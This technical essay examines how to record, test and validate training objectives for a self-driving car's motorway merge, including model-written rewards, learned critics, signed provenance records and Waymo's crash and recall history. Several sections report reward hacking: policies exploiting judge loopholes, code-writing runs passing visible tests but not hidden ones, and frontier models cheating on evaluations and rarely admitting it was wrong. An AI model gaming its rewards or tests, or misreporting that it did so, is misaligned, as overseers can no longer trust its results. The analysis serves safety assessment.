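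Kainan and Hershman's proposed format can store a model's written reasoning, which may give an engineer useful leads. But the justification in the trace table should not depend on that reasoning. The argument for the weight of 60 doesn't, because anyone can check the arithmetic. An engineer's memory can be wrong, as a model's written reasoning can, but an assessor can question the engineer and ask for a better argument.

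The language model that generated the merge reward may itself have learned from AI feedback. In that case, a second model scored its answers during training, and a third model's preferences were used to train the scorer. Car makers will rarely get this full history from a vendor. SLSA does not solve this problem, because the level it assigns to a piece of software does not depend on the levels of its dependencies.

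For the merge, the team should look in this history above all for AI feedback that trained both the generator and a critic, since that would make the critic's approval of the reward weaker evidence. The team should record the vendor and base model of each and ask the vendors about shared sources of feedback.

### Where the chain can stop

Every chain of provenance has to end somewhere. SLSA states that "there's no choice but to trust some platforms" and recommends keeping their number small. The following rule for where to stop tracing an objective is an inference from the cases above, and no standard requires it.

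The provenance chain can stop at an AI system if the team knows the system's exact version, people can read everything it contributed, and they check that contribution against requirements and tests that the system did not supply. The four-term merge reward meets these conditions, so its chain can stop at the language model, and the assessor does not need to know how the vendor trained that model.

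Nobody can read the millions of scores a critic produces, so its provenance record should include its training data and instructions. If another model produced the training data, the record should identify that model and continue back to examples or principles that a named person approved. The same applies to a teacher model that the merge policy imitates. If the vendor will not disclose the teacher's objective, the developer should state in the safety case that it is unknown and that the record stops there.

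One objection is that a language model could have learned, by accident or through an attack, to write rewards with subtle flaws that the tests miss. Four readable terms leave little room for such flaws, far less than 400 lines of code. A developer who wants to stop tracing provenance early therefore has a reason to keep the reward short.

The chain in the trace table ends at a human decision. For V, that decision is the 3 m/s² braking limit, listed with the name of the engineer who signed it.

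### Making the records tamper-evident

Ordinary project files are easy to change after an accident or before an audit. An attestation makes such changes detectable. The training platform writes a statement of what it produced and which inputs it used, then signs the statement with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement is unchanged.

SLSA, now in version 1.2, provides a format for this. In the merge project, the policy would be the product and the reward file an input. The highest of SLSA's three build levels requires a complete list of external parameters, but only a "best effort" list of dependencies, where the hashes of input files belong. A valid attestation could therefore lack the reward file's hash. An assessor should insist that the reward file appears as a parameter and its hash among the dependencies.

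Model signing is simpler and already in use. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature that can cover a model's weights, configuration files and datasets. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users can check the signature to confirm who published a model and that nobody has altered it since. When the specification came out, adding richer information, such as the sources of training data, was still planned. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, ranks basic signing as the lowest of three maturity levels, below records of a model's lineage and structured attestations.

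A bill of materials lists what a product contains. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for AI systems, which add to those for ordinary software. They include a model's hash, the models it derives from, the type of training and the methods used to create synthetic data. They have no field for a reward function or any other training objective. A developer could link to the reward file under "model training properties", but a bill of materials without that link would still be complete.

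Tools that record training as it happens are less mature. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype that trains a model and issues a signed bill of materials for it, but the prototype supports only a few pre-approved classification and regression workflows, so it could not train the merge policy. *Sentry* (2025) describes Atlas, a system that runs its attestation software inside protected hardware to resist tampering. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) still describes combining software supply-chain guarantees with AI provenance in one framework as an open challenge. Kainan and Hershman published a specification but do not report on a system in operation.

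None of these tools can ensure that a record is accurate or complete. As Kainan and Hershman explain, a valid signature shows who produced a statement, not that the statement is accurate or includes every relevant fact. An engineer could run the reward loop ten times, generating 400 candidates, and submit only the last run for signing. The attestation would be valid, but the assessor would see only 40 of the candidates.

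Kainan and Hershman suggest collecting the logs automatically, for example by sending all calls to the model through a proxy that records them, and keeping the logs and signing key where the AI agent cannot reach them. For the merge, the engineers should not be able to reach them either. A proxy misses any call that bypasses it, so the assessor could also compare the number of logged calls with the vendor's usage bill.

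## Testing the objective before training on it

Once the merge team has recorded a reward, engineers can find many of its flaws before training starts. They can run the reward code on invented drives and compare the scores in minutes. Training takes much longer, about ten days for Sony's racing AI GT Sophy, according to Ma and colleagues.

### The break-even risk

The reward R = S − 50·C gives one point per second at target speed and subtracts 50 for a collision. If forcing its way into a short gap gets the car to target speed 20 seconds sooner than waiting would, the car earns 20 extra points. A collision with probability p loses it 50p points on average, so forcing the gap scores higher than waiting at any collision risk below 40%.

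This calculation ignores the points that a crashed car can no longer earn. If the drive would otherwise have scored 45, including those points lowers the break-even risk to 21%, which is hardly better.

By the same calculation, the penalty would have to equal the gain of 20 points divided by the highest acceptable risk. That is 20,000 points for a risk of one in 1,000, and 20 million for one in a million.

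A collision penalty of 20 million points also causes problems in training. A policy early in training that crashes in one merge out of ten loses 2 million points per merge on average, while a car that never moves scores 0, so the policy learns not to move. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem and suggests starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the collision penalty gradually as the policy improves.

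Once the policy drives well, crashes become too rare to learn from. At a risk of one in a million, a batch of 10,000 simulated merges has a 99% chance of containing no crash, in which case the penalty has no effect on what the policy learns from that batch. When a crash occurs, the loss of 20 million points outweighs everything else in the batch. The penalty averages 20 points per merge, and estimating that average to within about 2 points would take about 100 million merges.

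An easier remedy is to penalise something more common than a crash. The V term from the revised reward subtracts 60 points whenever the car crosses the lane line with too short a gap behind it, so forcing such a gap now always loses 60 points to gain 20. The break-even is still 40% for any gap long enough to satisfy R1, so the V term protects people only as well as R1 does.

Developers can also take safety out of the sum and make it a hard constraint or a higher-ranked rule. With a hard constraint, training maximises time at target speed subject to a limit, such as at most one R1 violation in 10,000 merges. A common method raises the penalty while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it afterwards, so developers don't have to guess a weight. With ranked rules, training compares policies on safety first and compares them on speed only when they tie. If this ranking were applied strictly,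 the car would stay on the slip road forever, because waiting is nearly always a little safer, so the developer has to add a threshold below which two risks count as equal.

With both methods, a person still has to set a number, but that number is a rate of violations, which an engineer can write into a requirement and defend. A limit on collisions would have the same problem as the large penalty, because there are too few crashes, so the limit should apply to R1 violations too.

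### Rewards that people wrote

Human authors make the same mistake. Knox and colleagues examined driving rewards from 19 research publications, most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. For nine of these rewards, they could calculate scores for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher score.

They then calculated the break-even risk for all nine, expressed as the number of kilometres per collision at which driving scores the same as staying parked. None of the rewards demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The most cautious reward would still favour driving with a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues would not hold to real-world standards.)

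At least 13 of the 19 rewards also included terms for how to drive rather than what the drive should achieve. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove satisfactorily.

These were research projects, and some of the low collision penalties probably reflect the training problems above. But people wrote every one of the rewards, so an assessor should not accept a reward more readily because a person wrote it. Knox and colleagues turned their findings into eight sanity checks, which anyone can apply to the merge reward:

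| Check | Result for R = S − 50·C |
|---|---|
| Does it reward a way of driving instead of an outcome? | Yes. Time at target speed stands in for a good merge. |
| Does it rank drives as people would? | Only in short drives. If the car reaches target speed after 15 seconds, a crash halfway scores above staying parked once drives last more than 130 seconds. |
| How much risk does it tolerate? | 40%, for a gain of 20 seconds |
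| Does it have loopholes? | Driving along the hard shoulder at target speed earns full points. |
| Does it leave out an outcome? | Yes, hard braking by the vehicle behind |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | No |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes. The generation loop automates trial and error. |
| Is the whole training problem on record? | Only if the team also recorded the drive length, time step and discounting |

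Knox and colleagues consider a reward flawed if it fails any of the first four checks, and treat failure on any of the others as a warning. They worry about designing rewards by trial and error because the final reward may suit only the learning algorithm, simulator and training length that the designers happened to use.

### Reviewing model-written code

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from these checks. It also argued that nobody can manually verify some of the checks, such as the search for loopholes, in realistically complex traffic. No published study appears to have run all eight checks on a collection of model-written rewards.

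The closest work, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), audits rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for small grid-world puzzles, such as finding a key and opening a door. Two faults recurred. In "reward flooding", the agent repeatedly collects intermediate bonuses without finishing the task. In the other, the reward code uses the simulator's interface incorrectly, for example by treating a variable as if it meant something else. In a puzzle with lava to avoid, agents succeeded 64% of the time with no extra reward and 38% with the model's first attempt at one, though results varied widely.

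On one door puzzle, Wang and colleagues estimated that 96% of the variation in success came from which reward the model wrote (uncertainty range: 66% to 100%). Most of the risk there came from the reward rather than the training, which is a good reason to test the reward before training on it.

A code reviewer can look for both faults by checking whether the car can collect a term repeatedly and whether every variable means what the code assumes. Suppose that in the merge the simulator reports the distance between the centres of two cars, each 4.5 metres long, and the code treats it as the gap between their bumpers. The code then overestimates every gap by 4.5 metres, and V stays at 0 in merges that violate R1. Wang and colleagues run the code on dummy inputs, which shows that it runs but does not rule out either fault.

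A short training run can expose other faults. Wang and colleagues raise a warning when an agent scores high on average but completes fewer than 20% of its tasks. The warning was unreliable for simulated running and hopping, which have no clear point of success. A merge team can use short runs to reject a broken reward, but should not use them to choose between plausible ones. *RHyVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards for a robot arm opening a cabinet by briefly training copies of the same policy on each. While the policy was weak, the rankings were unstable or favoured a reward that mainly helps early in training, and a different reward performed best later.

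### Comparing pairs of drives

People find it hard to say how many points a merge deserves, but they can often say which of two merges is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such judgements into a test called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result ranges from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

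Here are six pairs for the merge, with the score of the preferred drive first:

| The safety expert prefers | S − 50·C | S − 50·C − 60·V |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a long gap to cutting in and crashing | 39 and −50 | 39 and −110 |
| Waiting to stopping at the end of the slip road | 39 and 0 | 39 and 0 |
| Stopping to cutting in and crashing | 0 and −50 | 0 and −110 |
| Waiting to a cut-in that makes the driver behind brake hard | 39 and **45** | 39 and −15 |
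| Stopping to the same cut-in | 0 and **45** | 0 and −15 |
| Waiting to driving along the hard shoulder | 39 and **50** | 39 and **50** |

The first reward agrees with the expert on three pairs and disagrees on three (in bold), so its coefficient is 0, no better than chance. The second agrees on five and scores 0.67, but its one disagreement would lead cars to drive on the hard shoulder at 108 km/h. An assessor should therefore ask to see every disagreement, and the team should treat any pair that involves a safety requirement as pass or fail.

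These pairs do not reveal the 40% break-even, because the reward and the expert both rank a crash last. Finding it requires the expert to compare gambles, which Muslimani and colleagues allow. In their driving example, a successful trip scores 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. Driving that crashes on one trip in ten scores 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, though few experts would. Driving keeps that advantage until the crash rate reaches one in six.

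Muslimani and colleagues tried the coefficient with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, who chose between reward functions for a simple test problem. The practitioners were 41% more successful at choosing ones that trained good policies when they had the coefficient. The study was small and did not involve driving.

The expert's pairs should come from the hazard analysis, and the team should withhold some from the generator. *DriveMind* (2025) describes a method that uses a small set of human-annotated drives to select among generated driving rewards, and warns that the selected code may be overfitted. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the coefficient to tuning and learning rewards. Pairs used for either purpose cannot also serve as the final test.

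### Searching for unsafe drives that score well

The pairs can only include dangerous drives that someone has thought of, but a search can find others. A program varies the car's speed, position and timing thousands of times, calculates the reward for each drive, and lists the highest-scoring drives that break a safety rule. This requires a simulator but no trained policy. The 2024 review suggests that existing tools for generating critical traffic scenarios could be a starting point.

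For the reward with the V term, such a search would soon produce a car that joins with a proper gap behind it and then drives two metres behind the lorry in front. R1 covers only the vehicle behind, so this drive scores 45. Knox and colleagues suggest confirming a loophole by changing the drive just enough to remove the bad behaviour and scoring it again. If keeping a safe distance from the lorry delays the car by 3 seconds, the score falls to 42, so the car scores higher by tailgating.

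A list of safety rules can have the same gap. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), robotics experts designed rewards for simulated driving, and the researchers judged the results with seven automatic tests for faults such as collisions and leaving the track. None of the tests detected tailgating. An engineer should therefore also watch the highest-scoring drives, including those that break no rule.

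The team should also vary the weights. If the weight on V were 40 instead of 60, a cut-in would score 5, more than stopping. Simulator settings can have the same effect. If the engineers double the length of a drive to 120 seconds, the cut-in scores 105 − 60 = 45, although nobody has changed the reward code.

The weights in a generated reward deserve particular attention. Ma and colleagues had a language model write rewards for a racing task, then adjusted the weights of those rewards to match the best one. Their correlation with the best reward rose to nearly 1, which means the model had mostly been writing the same reward with different weights.

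### Extra terms that leave the best policy unchanged

The intermediate terms in generated rewards can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra term that cannot. The developer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, which gives every situation a number. Each time the car moves from situation s to situation s′, the reward gains

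F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less. Added up over a whole drive, the potentials of all the situations in between cancel, leaving only those of the first and last. The car therefore cannot collect extra points by taking a particular route or going in circles. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added term may change the best policy, unless the developer can make further assumptions about the task.

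*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that if drives have a finite length, the potential must be zero in every final situation. Suppose there is no discounting and Φ is 30 in the motorway lane and 0 on the slip road. The car gains 30 points when it joins the motorway and should lose them when the drive ends. If the developer forgets to subtract them, a cut-in scores −15 + 30 = 15. It now scores higher than stopping, so the extra term has cancelled the effect of the V penalty.

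Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* that a language model supply the potential by scoring the agent's progress. Wrong scores could then slow learning but would not change the best policy, a guarantee that Eureka's free-form reward code lacks. They confirmed this on a three-state example with potentials up to 20 times the size of the ordinary reward.

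The full method divides a task into subgoals and scores the situations before and after each step against the current subgoal, so the terms no longer cancel when the subgoal changes. The three-state example has no subgoals, so it could not reveal this problem. A merge project can avoid it by using one fixed potential.

The merge team could then have people write the base reward, with its terms for speed, collisions and short gaps, and have the language model contribute only a potential. The assessor could concentrate on the base reward. However, the guarantee preserves whatever the base reward favours, including a 40% collision risk. It also applies only to the best possible policy, and training usually stops before reaching it.

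### Testing a critic

The team can test only a critic's scores. Knox and colleagues consider blind trust in a learned reward particularly unacceptable in safety-critical applications, and suggest their sanity checks as a partial test.

Researchers usually test an objective by measuring its agreement with people. *DriveJudge* (2026) uses 862 pairs of driving trajectories and counts how often the critic scores the preferred one higher. GPT-4 proposed the preferences, people verified them, and the researchers removed ambiguous pairs, so a good result is weak evidence that the critic judges close calls well. *DriveReward* (2026) found that larger open models judged trajectories more accurately than smaller ones, and that training a small model on driving data improved it greatly.

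A critic can have high average accuracy and still get the most important cases wrong. If 20 of the 862 pairs involved short gaps and the critic got only those 20 wrong, its accuracy would be 97.7%. The merge team should report accuracy separately for each hazard.

Training on a critic's scores may allow too much risk even if the critic ranks every pair correctly. Suppose it gives 0.9 to a quick merge, 0.8 to a patient one and 0 to a crash, and experts agree with that order. Training on these scores favours the quick merge until its crash risk reaches 11%. Lowering that threshold to one in a million would require scores for the two successful merges that are within a millionth of a point of each other. No critic that grades on a short scale can do this reliably, so the collision penalty or constraint should come from outside the critic.

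If a critic predicts probabilities, engineers can check its calibration, meaning whether events happen as often as it predicts. Out of 100,000 simulated merges with a predicted crash risk of 0.1%, about 100 should end in a crash. If 400 do, a policy trained on the critic will accept gaps four times as dangerous as the developer intended.

Training can also lead the policy into situations that the critic has rarely seen. Engineers can prepare by giving the critic examples of driving that no sensible driver would produce, such as reversing up the slip road, and checking that it scores them low or flags them as unfamiliar.

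They also need to check what information the critic receives. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a language model's scores to the reward for simulated highway driving. The model received only the car's action, its speed and the time to a collision with the vehicle ahead, so even a better model could not have penalised a cut-in for its effect on the vehicle behind.

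Anvar and colleagues gave the same prompt to two small critic models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and tested each resulting policy on 100 merges. When the critic's score and the simulator's own reward had equal weight, the policy trained with Gemma 3 avoided a collision in 98% of merges, and the one trained with Qwen3 in 54%. A policy trained without a critic avoided a collision in 73%. Some of the difference may be due to chance in training, but a developer who replaces the critic model should repeat every test even if the prompt stays the same.

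### Predicting which flaw training will exploit

Accuracy is also a poor guide to which of a critic's flaws will matter. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on maths problems, with a second model judging its answers. Before training, they measured how often the small model produced each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted it. The product of the two rates correctly predicted which kind the small model would exploit first in all 12 main runs in which exploitation occurred, while the judge's error rate alone did so in only six. On hard problems, the small model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one run of three.

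The same method could work for the merge. Suppose the starting policy cuts in on 2% of merges and the critic approves 30% of those cut-ins, so approved cut-ins occur in 0.6% of all merges. Suppose the policy also uses the hard shoulder in 0.01% of merges and the critic approves 90% of those, so approved shoulder use occurs in 0.009% of all merges. Training would probably reinforce the cut-in first, so the team should fix that flaw first.

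Fixing one flaw in the objective would not be enough. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that the policy had come to exploit in two earlier runs, the policy exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later, in runs of 300 steps. In some runs, a second flaw also displaced the first, and the method does not predict such switches. The method also cannot cover a flaw that nobody has listed. The evidence comes from a single small policy, and the researchers had to plant the worthless answers in its earlier training because it almost never produced them on its own.

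Reward hacking also varies between runs with the same settings. *hacktrace* (2026) reports ten training runs of a code-writing model, differing only in their random seed. Seven ended in hacking, with programs that passed at least 90% of the visible tests but under 2% of the full set. Two runs collapsed, and one finished without either problem. In a second setting, two of ten runs ended in hacking. Testing the reward could show that hacking earns a high reward, but not which runs will end in hacking.

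Language models also cheat on tasks they are given after training, which matters if one of them writes the reward. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend as models became more capable. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. A generator that can see the expert's pairs might write a reward that fits those pairs and little else, and the merge team should not count the generator's denial as evidence that it hasn't.

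A sound reward can still produce a bad policy if the simulator is wrong. Anvar and colleagues noticed that slow cars in their simulator had fewer chances to collide, because faster traffic pulled ahead and left the road around them emptier. Training in that simulator can teach a car to merge slowly, and on a real motorway a slow merge needs a much longer gap.

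## Validating the behaviour of the trained system

Tests of the reward do not show how the trained policy will drive. One could argue that the merge team should have tested the policy directly, because the driver behind cares only about what the car does. Driving examiners also assess learners on how they drive, regardless of how they learned. Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, head of America's Governors Highway Safety Association, as saying that driverless technologies "should be judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles". Adkins was warning against overreaction to single incidents, but the same reasoning would make the origin of the objective irrelevant once the car has driven far enough.

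Three million safe merges are equally good evidence of safety whether an engineer or a language model wrote the reward, provided that the tested version is the one deployed, the tests resemble real use, and the person or system counting failures can recognise them. These conditions are harder to meet with a machine-generated objective, because developers can replace it easily and often, and because the system that produced it may also help to evaluate the result.

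### How much driving a claim needs

Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

China is leading a new ISO project on AI safety in cars that would set a numerical target. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) quotes Li Bo, a researcher at a Chinese institute for automotive standards, who gives the limit as one failure per 10,000 operating hours. Developers would divide this allowance among the car's AI subsystems in different scenarios. Demonstrating the overall rate takes 30,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred test cars could drive in a month at ten hours a day. If the merge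 function gets a tenth of the allowance and a car merges once an hour, the team needs 300,000 merges without a failure.

The target's strictness depends on what counts as a failure, which Li does not define. At an average of 30 mph, 10,000 hours is 300,000 miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles. If "failure" meant an injury crash, a system could meet the target by driving only slightly more safely than the average human. The target would be far more demanding if any breach of a safety requirement such as R1 counted as a failure.

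*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

### Waymo's record on city streets

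Waymo's cars have now driven almost that far, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo publishes a comparison of their crashes with those of human drivers in five areas. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the human rate of 3.77. Their rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 95% lower.

Waymo counts every crash it must report to the federal regulator, regardless of fault. The human crash rate comes from police reports and state mileage data. Waymo raises it to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police, and weights it towards the districts where its own cars drive most. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

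*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also reports a reduction, with 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The institute's researchers read the crash reports themselves and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. On that measure, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes overall, but the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and only 35% in San Francisco. The institute still had to rely on mileage figures that Waymo supplies voluntarily.

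Rear-end crashes are the most relevant to the merge, and Waymo's advantage in them is smaller. Its cars had 88 such crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had 169. At intersections the figures were 15 and 404. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the institute's figures, found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but that other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often. Many of the drivers behind were probably at fault, but a crash count doesn't show whether a driver was inattentive or the car in front had left too little room.

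Waymo acknowledges several limits to the record. The human benchmark leaves out freeways because Waymo has not yet driven enough freeway miles for a comparison. Waymo also has too few miles to judge fatal crashes separately, and it pools the miles from all its software releases. It does not offer the record as proof that its cars are safe enough, because it decides whether they are before each release, through its safety framework and safety case.

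### The freeway suspension

*Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* (Parks) describes 13 incidents in which Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo suspended its freeway service on 19 May 2026 and recalled its fleet. It began installing new software on 16 June to detect such zones and avoid entering them, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the federal recall record. It then resumed freeway rides.

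The problem came back, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car briefly used the shoulder while trying to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the department saw a pattern that earlier corrective measures had not fixed. By late November, Waymo had filed another recall for all 4,488 of its vehicles and was still working on a remedy.

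The suspension is consistent with the crash record. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, so they would not have counted as injury crashes even if the comparison had included freeways. A regulator can reasonably act on such events before anyone is hurt. The merge team should likewise count every R1 violation as well as every collision, and should not use a record from city streets as evidence about joining a motorway at 108 km/h.

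The causes of the autumn incidents are less clear. Parks reports that in some of the spring incidents the software prioritised avoiding other hazards. A badly weighted reward could produce a trade-off like that, but so could a hand-written planning rule, and the accounts of the recall do not mention training objectives.

A second case raises doubts about how well developers can confirm a fix. The federal regulator is investigating whether a late-2025 software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

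### When the objective changes

Pooling all software releases gives Waymo more statistical power, but an assessor has to approve a particular version. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and replaces its software every four weeks, so that each version covers 16 million miles:

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Expected in 16 million miles at that rate | What one version's record can show |
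|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 3.77 | 60 | An 82% reduction leaves about 11 crashes, a clear difference |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 3.4 | Even a perfect record only just beats the human rate at 95% confidence |
| Death | 0.011 (US average) | 0.17 | Almost nothing |

For the rarest and worst outcomes, the developer therefore has to rely on evidence from earlier versions. How much of that evidence still applies depends on what changed. If an engineer corrects a speed limit on the map, the team can list the roads affected, but retraining on a new reward can alter the policy's behaviour anywhere. When the merge team deletes the braking penalty B, it wants the car to stop more readily on the slip road, but the retrained policy may also follow lorries more closely or cross the line at a different speed.

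Retraining a critic can change the objective even if nobody edits a reward file, because the new version may score the same drive differently. The developer should treat each new critic version as a new objective.

When a team changes the reward and retrains the policy, a change analysis can establish which earlier safety work is still valid. The safety goals, the brake tests and the verification of a runtime monitor do not depend on the reward, so they carry over if the hardware and road conditions stay the same. Evidence about the policy's choices carries over only where the new policy makes the same choices as the old one, and the team can measure how often it does.

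Suppose the old policy completed 3 million recorded merges without violating R1, which puts its violation rate below one per million. The team recreates those merges in simulation with the new policy, starting well before the slip road, and finds that it drives differently in 2% of them. The old bound still covers the other 98%. For the changed merges to add at most one violation per million merges overall, the new policy must violate R1 in fewer than 50 per million changed merges. Showing this takes 60,000 changed merges without a violation, which is exactly the number the simulation provides (2% of 3 million). The team can concentrate its most careful checks on those merges. If all of them pass, the overall bound is two violations per million, at a combined confidence of at least 90%.

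The calculation assumes that the simulator is realistic. It also misses any danger that arises only in situations the old policy avoided, because the old records don't include those situations. A new policy that reaches slip roads 20 km/h faster would need new tests.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes a release process with twelve acceptance criteria, overseen by a steering committee and a safety board. Waymo repeats this process before each safety-relevant software update, new area or new vehicle, and treats its crash record as confirmation that the process works. This is a sensible use of pooled data, but it makes the number of releases the relevant sample size. If 30 releases in a row have turned out well, the chance that the next one will not could still be as high as 10% under the 3/n rule. The releases must also come from the same process. A developer that switches from hand-written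 to generated rewards has changed the process, so its older releases are weaker evidence about the next one.

### One model behind the driver, the simulator and the critic

Waymo's Critic, which checks fixes before release, shares a foundation model with the Driver and the Simulator. This creates a risk of what ISO 26262 calls a dependent failure.

If the shared model underestimates the speed of vehicles approaching from behind at night, the Driver accepts a gap that is too short, the Simulator generates traffic that approaches too slowly, and the Critic rates the gap as adequate. Because all three share the error, it first shows up when a real driver brakes hard.

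Training on the critic's feedback makes such an error harder to detect. If a policy leaves too short a gap in 1,000 of every million merges, an independent critic that misses 5% of these would overlook 50. But if 400 of the 1,000 come from a blind spot that the critic shares, it misses all 400 plus 5% of the other 600, or 430 in all. The developer then trains the policy until it no longer makes the 570 errors that the critic detects. Over the next million merges the critic finds no violations, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of three per million, although the true rate is 430 per million.

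This calculation is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that Waymo's system has such a blind spot. A critic can also have an advantage over the driver even when both use the same model, because it can check in the log whether the vehicle behind braked, which the driver had to predict. A large shared model may also perceive traffic better than several small independent ones, which would leave fewer errors to catch.

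Waymo has several safeguards outside this loop, including an onboard validation layer. That layer may depend partly on the model it checks, because the foundation model also produces "signals for trajectory validation". Waymo says it combines several complementary evaluation methods with expert human judgement to decide whether a release is ready. It also tests on closed courses and takes feedback from riders and local communities. Crashes, complaints and police reports are especially valuable because they don't pass through the foundation model first, but they arrive only after the car has made the error in traffic.

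An assessor could ask for direct tests of shared error before release. None of the following comes from a standard:

| Test | What the team does | Sign of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Compare whose errors the critic misses | Uses a separate radar to identify bad merges by the policy and by human drivers, then shows both sets to the critic without labels | The critic misses 5% of the human drivers' bad merges and 40% of the policy's |
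| Inject a fault | Removes a motorcycle from the features that the driver and critic share | The critic approves the resulting cut-in |
| Use an outside evaluator | Scores the same merges with the R1 formula and separately measured distances | Disagreements cluster in one condition, such as rain at night |
| Audit approved drives | Has people review a random sample of merges that the critic passed | The sample contains bad merges |

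The audit needs a large sample. To show that fewer than one merge in 1,000 is bad, reviewers would have to check 3,000 merges and find no bad ones, and their own errors would still affect the result.

Comparing two evaluators also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose the critic flags 60 bad merges, the radar check flags 50, and 40 appear on both lists. If the two miss errors independently, the total is about 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. They found 70 between them, so about five escaped both. If the evaluators tend to miss the same errors, the true number is higher, so the team should treat five as a minimum.

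### Whether the simulator deserves belief

Much of this evidence comes from simulation. Until autumn 2026, developers had no internationally agreed method for judging whether a simulator was trustworthy. ISO then published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, on qualifying virtual test environments. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the specification covers the simulator's performance, how it is developed and how a team uses it. Developers can use the results to support type approval under new UN rules, which still set their own requirements.

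To check the simulator, the merge team could record 1,000 real merges with gaps of 15 to 20 metres and compare how often the driver behind brakes harder than 3 m/s² on the road and in simulation. If 4% of real drivers do and only 1% of simulated ones, the simulator understates hard braking at these gaps by a factor of four. Running more simulations does not correct this error. After 300 million simulated merges without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is one per 100 million, but only in simulation. If the simulator misrepresents one merge in 10,000, the violation rate on real roads could still be about one in 10,000.

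The development process matters more when the simulator is itself a trained model. Waymo's simulator can follow text prompts to turn recorded scenes into synthetic camera and lidar data for different weather or times of day. An assessor would need to know what data the model was trained on and whether the policy or critic was trained on the same data. The new document may not settle every such question. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British developer that contributed to it, told Highways News that the company hopes it will be extended to the latest simulation methods.

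Simulation results depend partly on what the team chooses to measure. In a replay of recorded traffic, the vehicle behind does not react to the merging car, so a cut-in can end in a collision that a real driver would have avoided by braking. In a closed-loop simulation, the other vehicles do react, and the same cut-in counts as a success if the simulated driver always brakes in time. Measuring how hard the vehicle behind has to brake avoids much of this problem. The team should also validate the policy with traffic models that were not used in training, because the policy may have learned to rely on simulated drivers always giving way.

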